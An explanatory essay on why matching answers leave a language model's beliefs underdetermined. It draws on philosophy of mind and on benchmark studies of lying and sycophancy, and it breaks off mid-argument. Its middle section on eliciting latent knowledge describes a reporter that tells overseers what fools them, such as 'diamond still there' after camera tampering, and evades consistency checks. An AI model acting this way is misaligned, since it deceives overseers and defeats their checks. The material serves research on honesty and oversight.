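# Why behavioral agreement underdetermines what a language model believes

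## What it means to ask what a language model believes

A large language model is a computer program that continues a given piece of text. People who build, study and use these programs often describe them in words borrowed from human psychology, saying that a model knows a fact, believes a claim or prefers one option to another. Asking what a language model believes means asking when descriptions like these are true, or at least justified. Most of the available evidence is the text models produce.

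Suppose someone asks a model, in twenty different wordings, how hot an oven should be for a cake. One question is blunt, another comes from a nervous first-time baker, and another is a sentence with a blank to fill in. The model answers 350°F every time. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, also describes training a model to answer 450°F instead. Several explanations would fit the twenty matching answers. The model may believe that cakes bake at 350°F. It may have memorised the phrase "bake at 350°F", which appears in many recipes. It may be giving whatever answer the asker seems to expect, which for cakes is mostly 350°F. Or, if the conversation has cast it as a kitchen assistant, it may be giving the answer that suits the role. More than one of these explanations could be true at once.

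### What a language model is

In the strict sense of the term, according to Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, a large language model is a mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". A model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the function again. If "all" comes up, the next distribution might give "the" a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Longer answers work the same way:

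P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. The output is a spread of probabilities because the text that models learn from branches. The same opening words continue one way in one document and another way in the next, and a good predictor has to divide its bets.

So a model has a distribution over answers to a question rather than one answer, and each reply is a single draw. Anthropic's *Glossary* explains that a setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, with low values favoring the most probable tokens. Twenty identical replies are therefore weaker evidence of a lopsided distribution at a very low temperature than at a high one.

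The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, of which large models have hundreds of billions or more. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over trillions of words of text and adjust the weights to make the token that came next more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a base model cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers typically start with sample prompts and good responses, then steer the model toward the kinds of response that human raters ranked higher.

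After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. As Jurafsky and Martin stress, a prompt changes only the context and the activations, so these vary from one conversation to the next. The context window holds the text that the model can take into account, up to a million tokens for the largest Claude models according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes a text. The context usually opens with a system prompt, an instruction that the company running the service places before the user's words and that often assigns the model a role.

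Each explanation of the cake answers can be traced to these parts. Repetition in the pretraining text could fix the phrase in the weights. Fine-tuning on human rankings could teach deference to the asker, and a system prompt could set the role. Someone may also have pasted a recipe into the conversation, and the model copied the number from there. Partly for this reason, researchers distinguish the weights from an instance, which is the weights together with one text in the context window. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) name the base model, the instance and the persona that a model adopts as candidates for what would hold a belief, if anything does.

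A description of the training objective cannot by itself settle whether a language model has beliefs. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer that a system cannot believe anything because it predicts tokens. Next-token prediction is the objective that shaped the model during pretraining, but it does not fully describe what the resulting model does, and fine-tuning adds other objectives. Their point does not show that models have beliefs.

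### Saying, knowing, being confident and believing

When philosophers say that someone believes a claim, they mean that the person takes it to be the case (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). The belief needn't be important, and the person needn't be thinking about it. Most adults, for example, believe that they have heads. Philosophers disagree over whether such a belief is fundamentally a pattern in behavior or an inner state.

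Believing something differs from saying it. A Muscovite in 1937 could believe that Stalin's purges were wrong and never say so, and an actor says things on stage without believing them. A language model's statements are the easy part to establish, because the text is on the screen.

Believing also differs from knowing. The traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief, and most later accounts still treat it as belief with something added. Someone could believe that cakes normally bake at 450°F, but nobody could know it, because it is false. Machine-learning researchers often use "know" more loosely, to mean that the right answer is stored in the model and that some prompt will bring it out. A model can know something in this loose sense without believing it in the philosophers' sense.

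Confidence comes in degrees, usually measured from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A standard way to assign the number is by betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to $0.75 for a bet that pays $1 if it is open, so their degree of belief that it is open is 0.75. High confidence may still fall short of belief. A person with one ticket in a huge fair lottery might be 0.9999 confident that it will lose and yet, on some views, not believe that it will, because they regard the question as unsettled until the draw.

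A language model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, so these probabilities don't directly measure its confidence in a claim. For example, "350°F", "350 degrees" and "about 175°C" express more or less the same claim, but its probability is split among the three. Researchers can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but that number is itself a random draw. They can also count how often an answer recurs over many samples, but that frequency changes with the sampling temperature. Millière and Buckner discuss these problems, drawing on the work of Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), Keeling and Street conclude that even if models do have degrees of confidence, the attributions that researchers make may generally be false, because the methods behind them may not track the truth. That conclusion may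 be too pessimistic for the best current models, since Smolin and Wilder find that the probabilities such models state when asked predict their other answers and decisions fairly well.

### Belief and desire

Beliefs are about how things are, while desires are about how someone wants them to be. Values, as used here, are broader and more lasting desires, such as a standing preference for honest dealing or for meals without meat. Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by what follows when the world doesn't match them. If a baker believes the oven is at 350°F and it isn't, the baker has made a mistake. If the baker wants the oven to be at 350°F and it isn't, the baker hasn't made a mistake, but the oven needs adjusting.

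Everyday explanations of action need both a belief and a desire. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. If she lacked either the belief or the desire, this explanation would no longer make sense of the walk. For the same reason, no belief is tied to a fixed behavior. A person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think an umbrella would help.

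The same is true of language models. An answer of 350°F is consistent with a model that believes 350°F is right and has some tendency to answer truthfully. A choice between two recipes likewise reflects both what the model believes about the recipes and what it favors. Anyone who infers either a model's beliefs or its desires from its behavior is therefore assuming something about the other.

### Agreement and consistency

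"Behavioral agreement" means a match in outputs over some set of inputs. Two models agree when they give the same answers to the same questions, and a model agrees with a believer when it answers as someone who believed the claim would. The cake model agrees with a believer on its twenty questions, since a person who believed that cakes bake at 350°F would give the same answers.

Because each reply is a random draw, comparing single replies can understate how closely two models agree. Suppose two models have the same distribution over answers, giving 350°F with probability 0.9 and 325°F with probability 0.1. If each model answers once, independently, their replies match only 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A sound comparison requires many draws from each model, so that their distributions can be compared.

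Consistency is how well one model's outputs fit with one another, whether across wordings, across logically related questions, or between what the model states and what it chooses. Consistency and agreement, in either sense, can each occur without the other. A model that answered 450°F every time would be consistent but would disagree with nearly every baker, though it would agree with a believer of the falsehood. Two models that both answered 350°F to plain questions and 400°F to questions with a typo would agree with each other on every input, but neither would be consistent. All of these properties are relative to the inputs tested, so twenty direct questions about cake temperature don't show whether they would hold when a model is asked to program an oven.

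### Lies, mistakes and sycophancy

What a language model believes matters outside philosophy, partly because some of the most common criticisms of these models assume something about their beliefs. Suppose a model tells a user to bake a cake at 450°F. If it believes that figure, it has made a mistake. If it believes the right figure is 350°F and intends to mislead the user, it has lied. If it has no belief on the subject, it has neither made a mistake nor lied.

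Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) turned this into a test in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made so that the hearer will accept it. By that definition, a model that believed 450°F and output 350°F to mislead someone would be lying, even though the sentence is true. For each of 1,500 examples, they pressured the model to state a falsehood, then asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the fact was yes-or-no. They counted consistent neutral answers as the model's belief, and took inconsistent ones to mean it had none. The lie rates ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2, both old models by now. The accuracy of these rates depends on whether consistent neutral answers show what a model believes. Ren and colleagues also assumed the intent to mislead,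 which they built into the scenarios and did not check for separately.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers cannot find out what, if anything, a system takes to be true. Wilder goes further in an essay on whether models have beliefs. He argues that many questions about alignment, or making AI systems act in line with human interests, will be ill-posed if such notions turn out not to apply usefully to models.

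Sycophancy is a harder case than lying. The word covers a model's habit of going along with a user's false claim, and it suggests flattery, that the model has the right answer and gives it up to please. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, suspected that models often give way because they were unsure to begin with. They put each multiple-choice question to a model up to 100 times and computed the entropy of its answers,

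H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of samples that picked option a. H is zero when every sample agrees and one bit when the answers split evenly between two options. Next they gave the model a shorter version of the question, let it answer, suggested a new wrong option and invited it to switch. On economics questions Llama 3.3 70B switched 7.0 percent of the time where H had been zero and 77.2 percent of the time where it had not. Guo and colleagues reserve "pure sycophancy" for the first kind of case, on the grounds that the model was certain. But what they observed was a hundred matching answers, and a memorised phrase would produce those too.

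Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, raise another possibility, that the model has revised its answer because it treats the user's claim as evidence. They attached false claims to factual questions and varied who was making the claim. The four frontier models they tested followed a claim from an apparently credible outside source far more often than the same claim from the user. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, also made little difference, which is some evidence against flattery as the explanation. However, both versions of the prompt said that the score depended only on being correct, which may have weakened any tendency to flatter.

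In the cake example, a user insists on 450°F until the model agrees. The model may be flattering the user and still believe 350°F, it may have updated its belief, or it may have been unsure and not had much of a belief to begin with. The remedy depends on which of these is right. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to defer to the user, the models deferred less but also became less willing to accept answers from reliable sources. Across the frontier models, the two drops had a correlation of 0.87.

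## Why matching answers do not settle the question

Philosophers speak of underdetermination when the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Similarly, twenty answers of 350°F make it very unlikely that the model is picking temperatures at random, but they leave open whether it believes the figure.

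The argument that they must leave this open has three premises:

1. Anyone who tests a model observes a finite number of outputs.
2. Several incompatible hypotheses about what the model believes predict those outputs equally well.
3. Evidence that several hypotheses predict equally well cannot favor one of them over the others.
4. So the observed outputs alone do not fix what the model believes.

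### Testing the premises

The conclusion, 4, follows from premises 2 and 3 alone, but premise 1 is also true and makes premise 2 easier to accept. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph. Each new point eliminates infinitely many of them, but infinitely many remain. Testers can also ask only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just twenty tokens.

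The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which isn't true of every test. A model could hold the belief and also defer to askers, so the hypotheses are incompatible only if they specify where the answers come from. For example, one hypothesis could be that the model believes cakes should be baked at 350°F and answers from that belief, and the other that it has no belief about cakes and gives the answer the asker seems to expect.

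A mismatched answer can also underdetermine belief, because a belief predicts an answer only together with other assumptions, such as a tendency to answer truthfully. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists can only test hypotheses in groups, so a failed prediction shows that something in the group is wrong without showing what. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but this time Newton's theory was wrong. Similarly, if a model answers 400°F to a question with a typo, it may lack the belief, or it may have the belief and have been confused by the typo.

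Premise 3 is easiest to check with numbers. In its odds form, Bayes's theorem says:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. Let p be the claim that cakes bake at 350°F, and suppose that every asker expects p. Suppose also that "believes p" and "gives the answer the asker expects" each predict the answer "p" with probability 0.95 on every paraphrase, independently. After n such answers the likelihood ratio is

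(0.95 / 0.95)ⁿ = 1

whatever n is. An occasional "not p" doesn't help either, because both hypotheses give it a probability of 0.05. Someone who started at even odds will still be at even odds after a million paraphrases. The paraphrases do count against other hypotheses. If the model were guessing between "p" and "not p", each "p" would have a probability of only 0.5, so twenty of them favor belief over guessing by (0.95 / 0.5)²⁰, or about 376,000 to one.

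A tester can learn more by adding one question from an asker who wrongly expects "not p" than from the million paraphrases. For example, a model that believes p might still answer "p" with probability 0.9, while a model that follows the asker would do so with probability 0.1. If the answer is "p", the likelihood ratio is 9, and even odds become a 90 percent probability that the model believes p. If the answer is "not p", the ratio is 1/9, and the probability falls to 10 percent.

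But the ratio of 9 depends on the two assumed probabilities. Shapira and colleagues raised the possibility that models treat a user's claim as evidence. A believer that did so might stick to "p" only 60 percent of the time, which would reduce the ratio to 6. And a model that had merely memorised "bake at 350°F" might answer "p" as often as a believer would. The ratio between those two hypotheses is 1 again, so the tester needs a different question to distinguish them.

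### From observed answers to dispositions

Three gaps separate a transcript from a belief, and different evidence bears on each. The first is between the answers testers have seen and all of the model's dispositions. The second is between those dispositions and the model's inner workings. The third is between all the physical facts about the model and the content of its beliefs, meaning what those beliefs represent as true.

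A disposition is what a system would do in a given circumstance, whether or not the circumstance ever arises. A glass that nobody drops is still disposed to shatter. Similarly, a model with fixed weights has a definite distribution over outputs for every prompt that fits in its context window, including prompts that nobody will ever write. Researchers can return the model to exactly the same state before each prompt, which they could never do with a person, and they can try any prompt they choose, but they can't try them all.

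Random sampling closes part of this gap. Suppose testers draw 1,000 questions independently from a large pool, and the model answers each one as a believer would. If its true rate of disagreement on the pool is r, the chance of seeing no disagreements in n questions is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives a 95 percent upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*. For n = 1,000, the bound is 0.299 percent. Statisticians usually approximate the bound as 3/n and call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* describes the approximation as very accurate when n is large.

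The bound covers only questions drawn in the same way from the same pool, so it does not extend from questions about cakes to programming an oven. Even within the pool, the rare disagreements can be the cases that matter. Suppose one asker in 10,000 expects the wrong temperature, and the model gives in to every one of them. A test of 1,000 random questions would include none of these askers about 90 percent of the time, and the model would then get a perfect score. Its true rate of disagreement, 0.01 percent, is also well inside the bound. Machine-learning researchers know a version of this problem from image classifiers. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) write in *Predicting is not Understanding* that accuracy on familiar data can't identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data without further assumptions.

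### From dispositions to inner workings

Even if testers had the model's answer to every possible question, they might still not know how it produces those answers. For example, two programs can correctly multiply any pair of three-digit numbers, one by calculating the product and the other by looking it up in a stored table. Testers couldn't tell the programs apart by their answers, but they could by reading the code.

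Whether a difference like this matters to belief depends on what belief is. Interpretationists attribute whatever beliefs best predict a system's behavior, assuming it is roughly rational, so for them a complete account of how the system is disposed to behave may settle what it believes. Representationalists require an inner state with the right content and causal role, so they would want to examine the system's internal states.

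Inner workings also matter in practice because they determine what a system will do in situations nobody has tested. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, could produce footage that looks just as good.

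To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere. So the developers add a component called the reporter and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on easy scenarios, where people can tell what happened and label the right answers.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of the vault into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for example, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. In the easy scenarios people are always right, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same training scores. If the people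 who label the answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistakes. When a plan fools everyone watching, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

This resembles the choice in the Bayesian example, with the human simulator as the model that gives the expected answer. Here, though, the developers may be unable to ask the question that gave a ratio of 9, because it requires a case in which the observers are wrong and someone else knows it. One proposal is to have a person secretly tamper with the vault and then label the footage. But a human simulator could pass this test by imitating a more thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could have thought of. It would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands.

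Christiano and colleagues' example shows that good answers in training are compatible with either an honest reporter or a human simulator, but not which is more likely in a real model. They were deliberately looking for worst cases and didn't estimate how often training would produce a human simulator. They also thought it plausible, at first glance, that a reporter trained on easy questions would go on to answer hard ones honestly.

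Christiano and colleagues also considered checking the reporter's answers against one another. Given two nearly identical scenarios, with the tampering obvious in only one, a human simulator would report tampering only in that one, and the mismatch might expose the simulator. But training against such checks may produce a reporter whose answers merely look consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency would be enough to determine the truth, but they describe their argument as "very far from watertight". *ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, covers a similar proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers are harder to predict. A bad reporter could earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the footage.

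### From physical facts to content

Two well-known arguments in philosophy imply that researchers couldn't work out what a model believes even if they knew every physical fact about it, including every activation. On these arguments, there would be no further fact to work out.

W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "gavagai", and the translator writes down "rabbit". But "undetached rabbit part" would fit just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. The translator could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, this wouldn't help, because the words the translator takes to mean "is the same as" might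 mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

Noam Chomsky objected that Quine's indeterminacy of translation was only ordinary underdetermination. Theories in physics also go beyond the evidence, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that choosing a theory of the physical world settles the facts about trees, but two translators who accept the same physical theory can still translate a speaker in incompatible ways. He concluded that neither translation is the correct one.

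Quine reached this conclusion by treating facts about observable behavior as the only physical facts that bear on meaning. Someone who thinks brain states or activations also help determine meaning need not accept it. Nick Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and is probably not very high.

Saul Kripke's argument, which he drew from his reading of Wittgenstein, puts no such limit on the facts. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57, and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quus:

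x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

On that reading, the right answer is 5, and every sum the person has done fits both functions. The sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about their mind and behavior, then asks which of those facts makes it true that they meant plus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the argument applies to the contents of beliefs as much as to the meanings of words.

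The obvious answer is that the person was disposed to say 125 all along. Kripke had several objections to this:

- Dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri too, even though it will never get there, so perhaps people's dispositions also extend to cases they will never reach. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, but a person would need a vastly bigger brain to add the numbers in question.
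- Dispositions include mistakes. Take someone who always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix what she means, she isn't adding badly. She is correctly computing some other function.
- Dispositions concern what people will answer, while what they mean by "plus" seems to bear on what they ought to answer.

The problem of mistakes also applies to the model that Slocum and colleagues trained to answer 450°F. If we say the model has a false belief about cakes, we are assuming that something other than its answers about cakes makes it a belief about cakes.

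According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke's solution on Wittgenstein's behalf is to give up the search for a fact that constitutes meaning. Instead, members of a community may say that a speaker means plus by "plus" if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. If the same standard applied to language models, matching answers could justify people in saying what a model means, but would not reveal a hidden fact about it.

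### Objections

A natural objection is that all induction faces this problem. Physicists can still do physics even though any number of theories would fit their finite observations. The philosopher Larry Laudan raised roughly this objection to underdetermination arguments. In his view, these arguments show that rival hypotheses are logically possible and then treat them all as equally reasonable.

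In the cake example, this lets us dismiss some rival explanations, such as the idea that the model believes cakes bake at 350°F until 2030 and at 450°F after that. But the rivals that matter here, such as memorisation and deference, have some independent support from how developers train and prompt models.

The comparison with physics also suggests that much of the doubt about what a model believes is temporary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes underdetermination by the evidence available now from underdetermination by all possible evidence. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed, so no measurement could decide between them. But seeing how a model answers someone who holds a mistaken view can help to distinguish belief from deference. Of the three gaps, only the one between physical facts and content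 would remain no matter how much anyone learned about the model.

Another reply is that simpler hypotheses should get higher priors, and that "it believes p" is simpler than an explanation based on deference. This is consistent with Premise 3. If belief starts out four times as plausible as deference, its probability is 80 percent both before and after the paraphrases. But the confidence then comes entirely from the prior, which needs its own defense.

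Preferring the simpler mechanism may not select for honest reporting, because honest reporting isn't always simpler. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complex reporters, reasoning that a human simulator needs an entire model of a human, while a direct translator needs only a sort of dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's picture of the world gets more complicated, and the model of the human doesn't, so for a large enough predictor the human simulator would be simpler. Simplicity doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic either. It can guide a choice between "she means plus" and "she means quus", but the sceptic asks what would make either of them true.

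The last objection is that if matching answers can't show that a model believes something, they can't show that a person does either. I think this is fair as a response to Quine and Kripke, at least to the extent that their arguments apply to people just as much as to models and so give no reason to treat models differently. Critics of Quine, including Blackburn and John Searle, go further and take this as a reason to reject his conclusion, since people ordinarily know what they themselves mean and believe.

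The other two gaps are narrower for people than for models. Someone who says that cakes bake at 350°F usually also sets the oven to 350°F. Their listeners have similar brains and know from experience what it is like to say something because they believe it. Even so, people don't always take one another's answers at face value. An employee who has agreed with the boss in twenty meetings hasn't given much evidence of their own opinion, and a colleague who wanted to know it would ask when the boss wasn't there.

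## Belief as a pattern in behavior

The colleague who waits until the boss is away to question the employee is still only observing behavior, though in a better-chosen situation. According to one family of theories, knowing everything the employee would say and do in every situation would leave nothing more to learn about what the employee believes. Such a theory implies that two language models with exactly the same dispositions have the same beliefs, however differently they work inside.

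### The intentional stance

The best-known theory of this kind comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He wrote in 1981 that any system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). An observer who takes this stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. People do this with one another all the time, and chess players do it with computers. The predictions are often rough. In chess, according to Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), the stance usually rules out only ninety percent of the legal moves. In a position with thirty legal moves, that leaves three, which is still much better than guessing.

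Dennett used a picture of 900 dots to explain how beliefs, on this view, can be more than a useful fiction. The dots alternate in runs of ten black and ten white, forming five bars, with random errors added. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but giving the rule and then the exceptions can take fewer. If each dot has a probability q of being wrong, the best code needs about 900 × H(q) bits, where H is entropy, plus a few bits for the rule. The first term is 422 bits when q is 10 percent and 730 when it is 25 percent. At 50 percent, it is back to 900 and the bars have disappeared. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the verbatim list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

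On his view, beliefs are real in the same sense. The description "it believes that cakes bake at 350°F, and it usually tells the truth" summarizes much of what a model might output, including recipes, corrections to other people's recipes and the settings in a program that controls an oven. But if the only behavior to summarize is twenty matching answers, "it outputs 350°F when someone asks about cakes" is just as short and fits just as well. Attributing a belief to a model adds something only when the model's behavior is varied and one belief explains the variety. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that this is often true of highly capable models.

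An interpreter might still find a pattern almost anywhere by using a long enough codebook to translate a system's states into beliefs. Millhouse (2021) therefore proposes a stricter test: a system instantiates a pattern well only if a short program can do the translation.

### Radical interpretation

In the 1970s the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs from scratch. Lewis imagined an interpreter trying to understand a man called Karl. The interpreter starts out knowing nothing about Karl's beliefs, his desires or the meanings of his words, and has to work out all three together.

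An interpreter has to work out what Karl believes and what he means together, because what he says depends on both. If he says that cakes bake at 350 degrees, he may mean Fahrenheit and be right, or he may mean Celsius and be wrong. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, by which the interpreter takes Karl to be consistent and mostly right, as far as possible, and so concludes that he means Fahrenheit. Lewis's version leaves more room for Karl to be wrong, because the interpreter attributes to him the beliefs that a reasonable person would have formed from his evidence.

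Charity partly solves the problem of mistakes raised by the model that Slocum and colleagues trained to answer 450°F. That model also gives ordinary answers about flour, eggs and what happens in an oven, so an interpreter who tries to read most of its beliefs as true will conclude that it is talking about cakes and has one fact wrong. Lewis's version of charity supports the same reading, since the training documents gave the temperature as 450°F and a reasonable reader might have believed them.

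In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers explains that Davidson's interpreter starts from facts about behavior, while Lewis's starts from all the physical facts, which for a language model would include its activations. So on Davidson's approach a model's inner workings are irrelevant to what it believes, but on Lewis's they may matter a lot. Chalmers adds that purely behavioral programs like Davidson's have gradually fallen out of favor.

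### Schwitzgebel's superficialism

Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is just to be disposed to act and react as extraverts do, and to believe something is likewise to have a certain pattern of dispositions. In his example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so if asked and to avoid buying a pair, which are behavioral dispositions. They will also tend to feel revolted at the sight of them, which is a phenomenal disposition because it involves conscious experience. And they will tend to think less of a friend's taste on learning that the friend wears them, which is a cognitive disposition because it leads to another mental state. These dispositions hold only when other things are equal, since the believer might say nothing to spare the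 friend's feelings, or wear the dungarees to put off an unwanted suitor.

For Schwitzgebel, brain states and low-level architecture matter to belief only insofar as they support the dispositions. He imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who share every disposition that goes with hating plaid dungarees but are built differently inside. Anyone who reserved "believes" for Trina would soon want another word for what the two have in common, and that word would be more useful, for example when choosing birthday presents.

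Conscious experience does count, however, so a language model that has none could at best be an in-between case. Schwitzgebel therefore defines a substitute, belief*, which leaves experience out. A model believes* a claim if:

- it consistently outputs the claim when someone asks about it directly;
- it often brings the claim in when it bears on another question;
- it rarely outputs denials of the claim, or professions of ignorance about it;
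- it draws the obvious inferences from the claim;
- all this stays fairly stable unless the model gets evidence against the claim.

The twenty questions about cakes test only the first of these. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought it probably wrong to credit such models with any belief* on the matter, although they were consistent enough about Paris being the capital of France to be credited with that belief*. He sets no sharp threshold and requires only that an attribution be good enough for the purpose at hand.

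### Applying the theories to language models

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the strongest conclusion, that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They then assume that mental capacities come as a network, so that answering a question requires beliefs and aims, for example, and conclude that ChatGPT has all of these capacities. They deny that their argument depends on any functionalist theory of the mind.

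A sceptic will resist the first step because, if "answers" already implies having a belief, whether ChatGPT answers questions is itself in dispute. Cappelen and Dever reply that this kind of doubt applies too widely, and people can ordinarily tell that someone has understood them without a theory of how brains work. But even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that ChatGPT has beliefs, not which ones. A model that answered 350°F because the asker expected it could also have beliefs, but the ones that explain its answer would be about the asker.

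Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give a more specific reason to attribute beliefs. A photocopier can pass on meaning from an original, and much of what models output might get its meaning from human writing in a similar way. But a model sometimes makes up a name for a new thing, and that name can't get its reference from an original. If the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, they would explain how the name refers. On the interpretationist view that Lederman and Mahowald discuss, a model can have them without being conscious and without any particular inner counterpart to them.

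The pattern also includes behavior other than talk. *AI Wellbeing* discusses language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act. Park and colleagues gave one such agent the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. A dispositionalist would have to consider all the agent's dispositions, not only what it says about the party, to find out whether it has beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein looked at models' dispositions to act and found the evidence inconclusive.

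Part of the difficulty may come from attributing one set of beliefs to the model as a whole. Simon Goldstein, who wrote an interpretationist guide to ChatGPT with Harvey Lederman in 2025, commented on the newsletter pauldfr that beliefs and desires belong to individual agents, roughly one per conversation. This would explain many apparent inconsistencies. But twenty answers from twenty conversations would then be one answer each from twenty agents, which share their weights but need not share all their beliefs.

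In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief that p if its behavior is interpretable as that of something that believes p. An interpretationist would define belief itself this way. Chalmers uses a separate term because most philosophers don't think that being interpretable in this way is enough for belief. An engineer can then ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux without settling whether it believes anything or which theory of belief is right.

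Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap", meaning that even simple systems can have them. A Roomba vacuum cleaner that carries a map of an apartment has quasi-beliefs about the apartment's shape. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the concept is too undemanding to be much help, since it also applies to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. He adds that a single instruction to play a villain can invert a model's quasi-beliefs, which suggests to him that they are predictions about what fits the context rather than psychological states. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) likewise describes models' beliefs as less stable than those of humans or animals, and far more dependent on context.

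Chalmers answers that a consistent core is enough to begin interpretation, even if a model has no quasi-beliefs on many subjects. That seems right, though incomplete. The villain instruction may not show much either, because actors also say villainous things when playing a role. An interpreter needs to know what the model does when it is no longer playing the villain.

### What these theories leave open

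According to a purely behavioral theory, a model's dispositions determine what it believes, regardless of its inner workings, but testers still see only some of those dispositions. The theory can assign different beliefs to the two reporters in Christiano and colleagues' vault example because their answers would differ in some cases, but developers may have no way to reveal the difference.

Even the complete pattern may fit more than one set of beliefs and desires. Suppose a model picks whichever action a has the highest expected value,

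Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

where P(s) is the probability it gives to each state of the world s, and U(a, s) is the value to it of doing a in that state. Only the products matter, so a lower probability can make up for a higher value. Take two models that are choosing what temperature to recommend:

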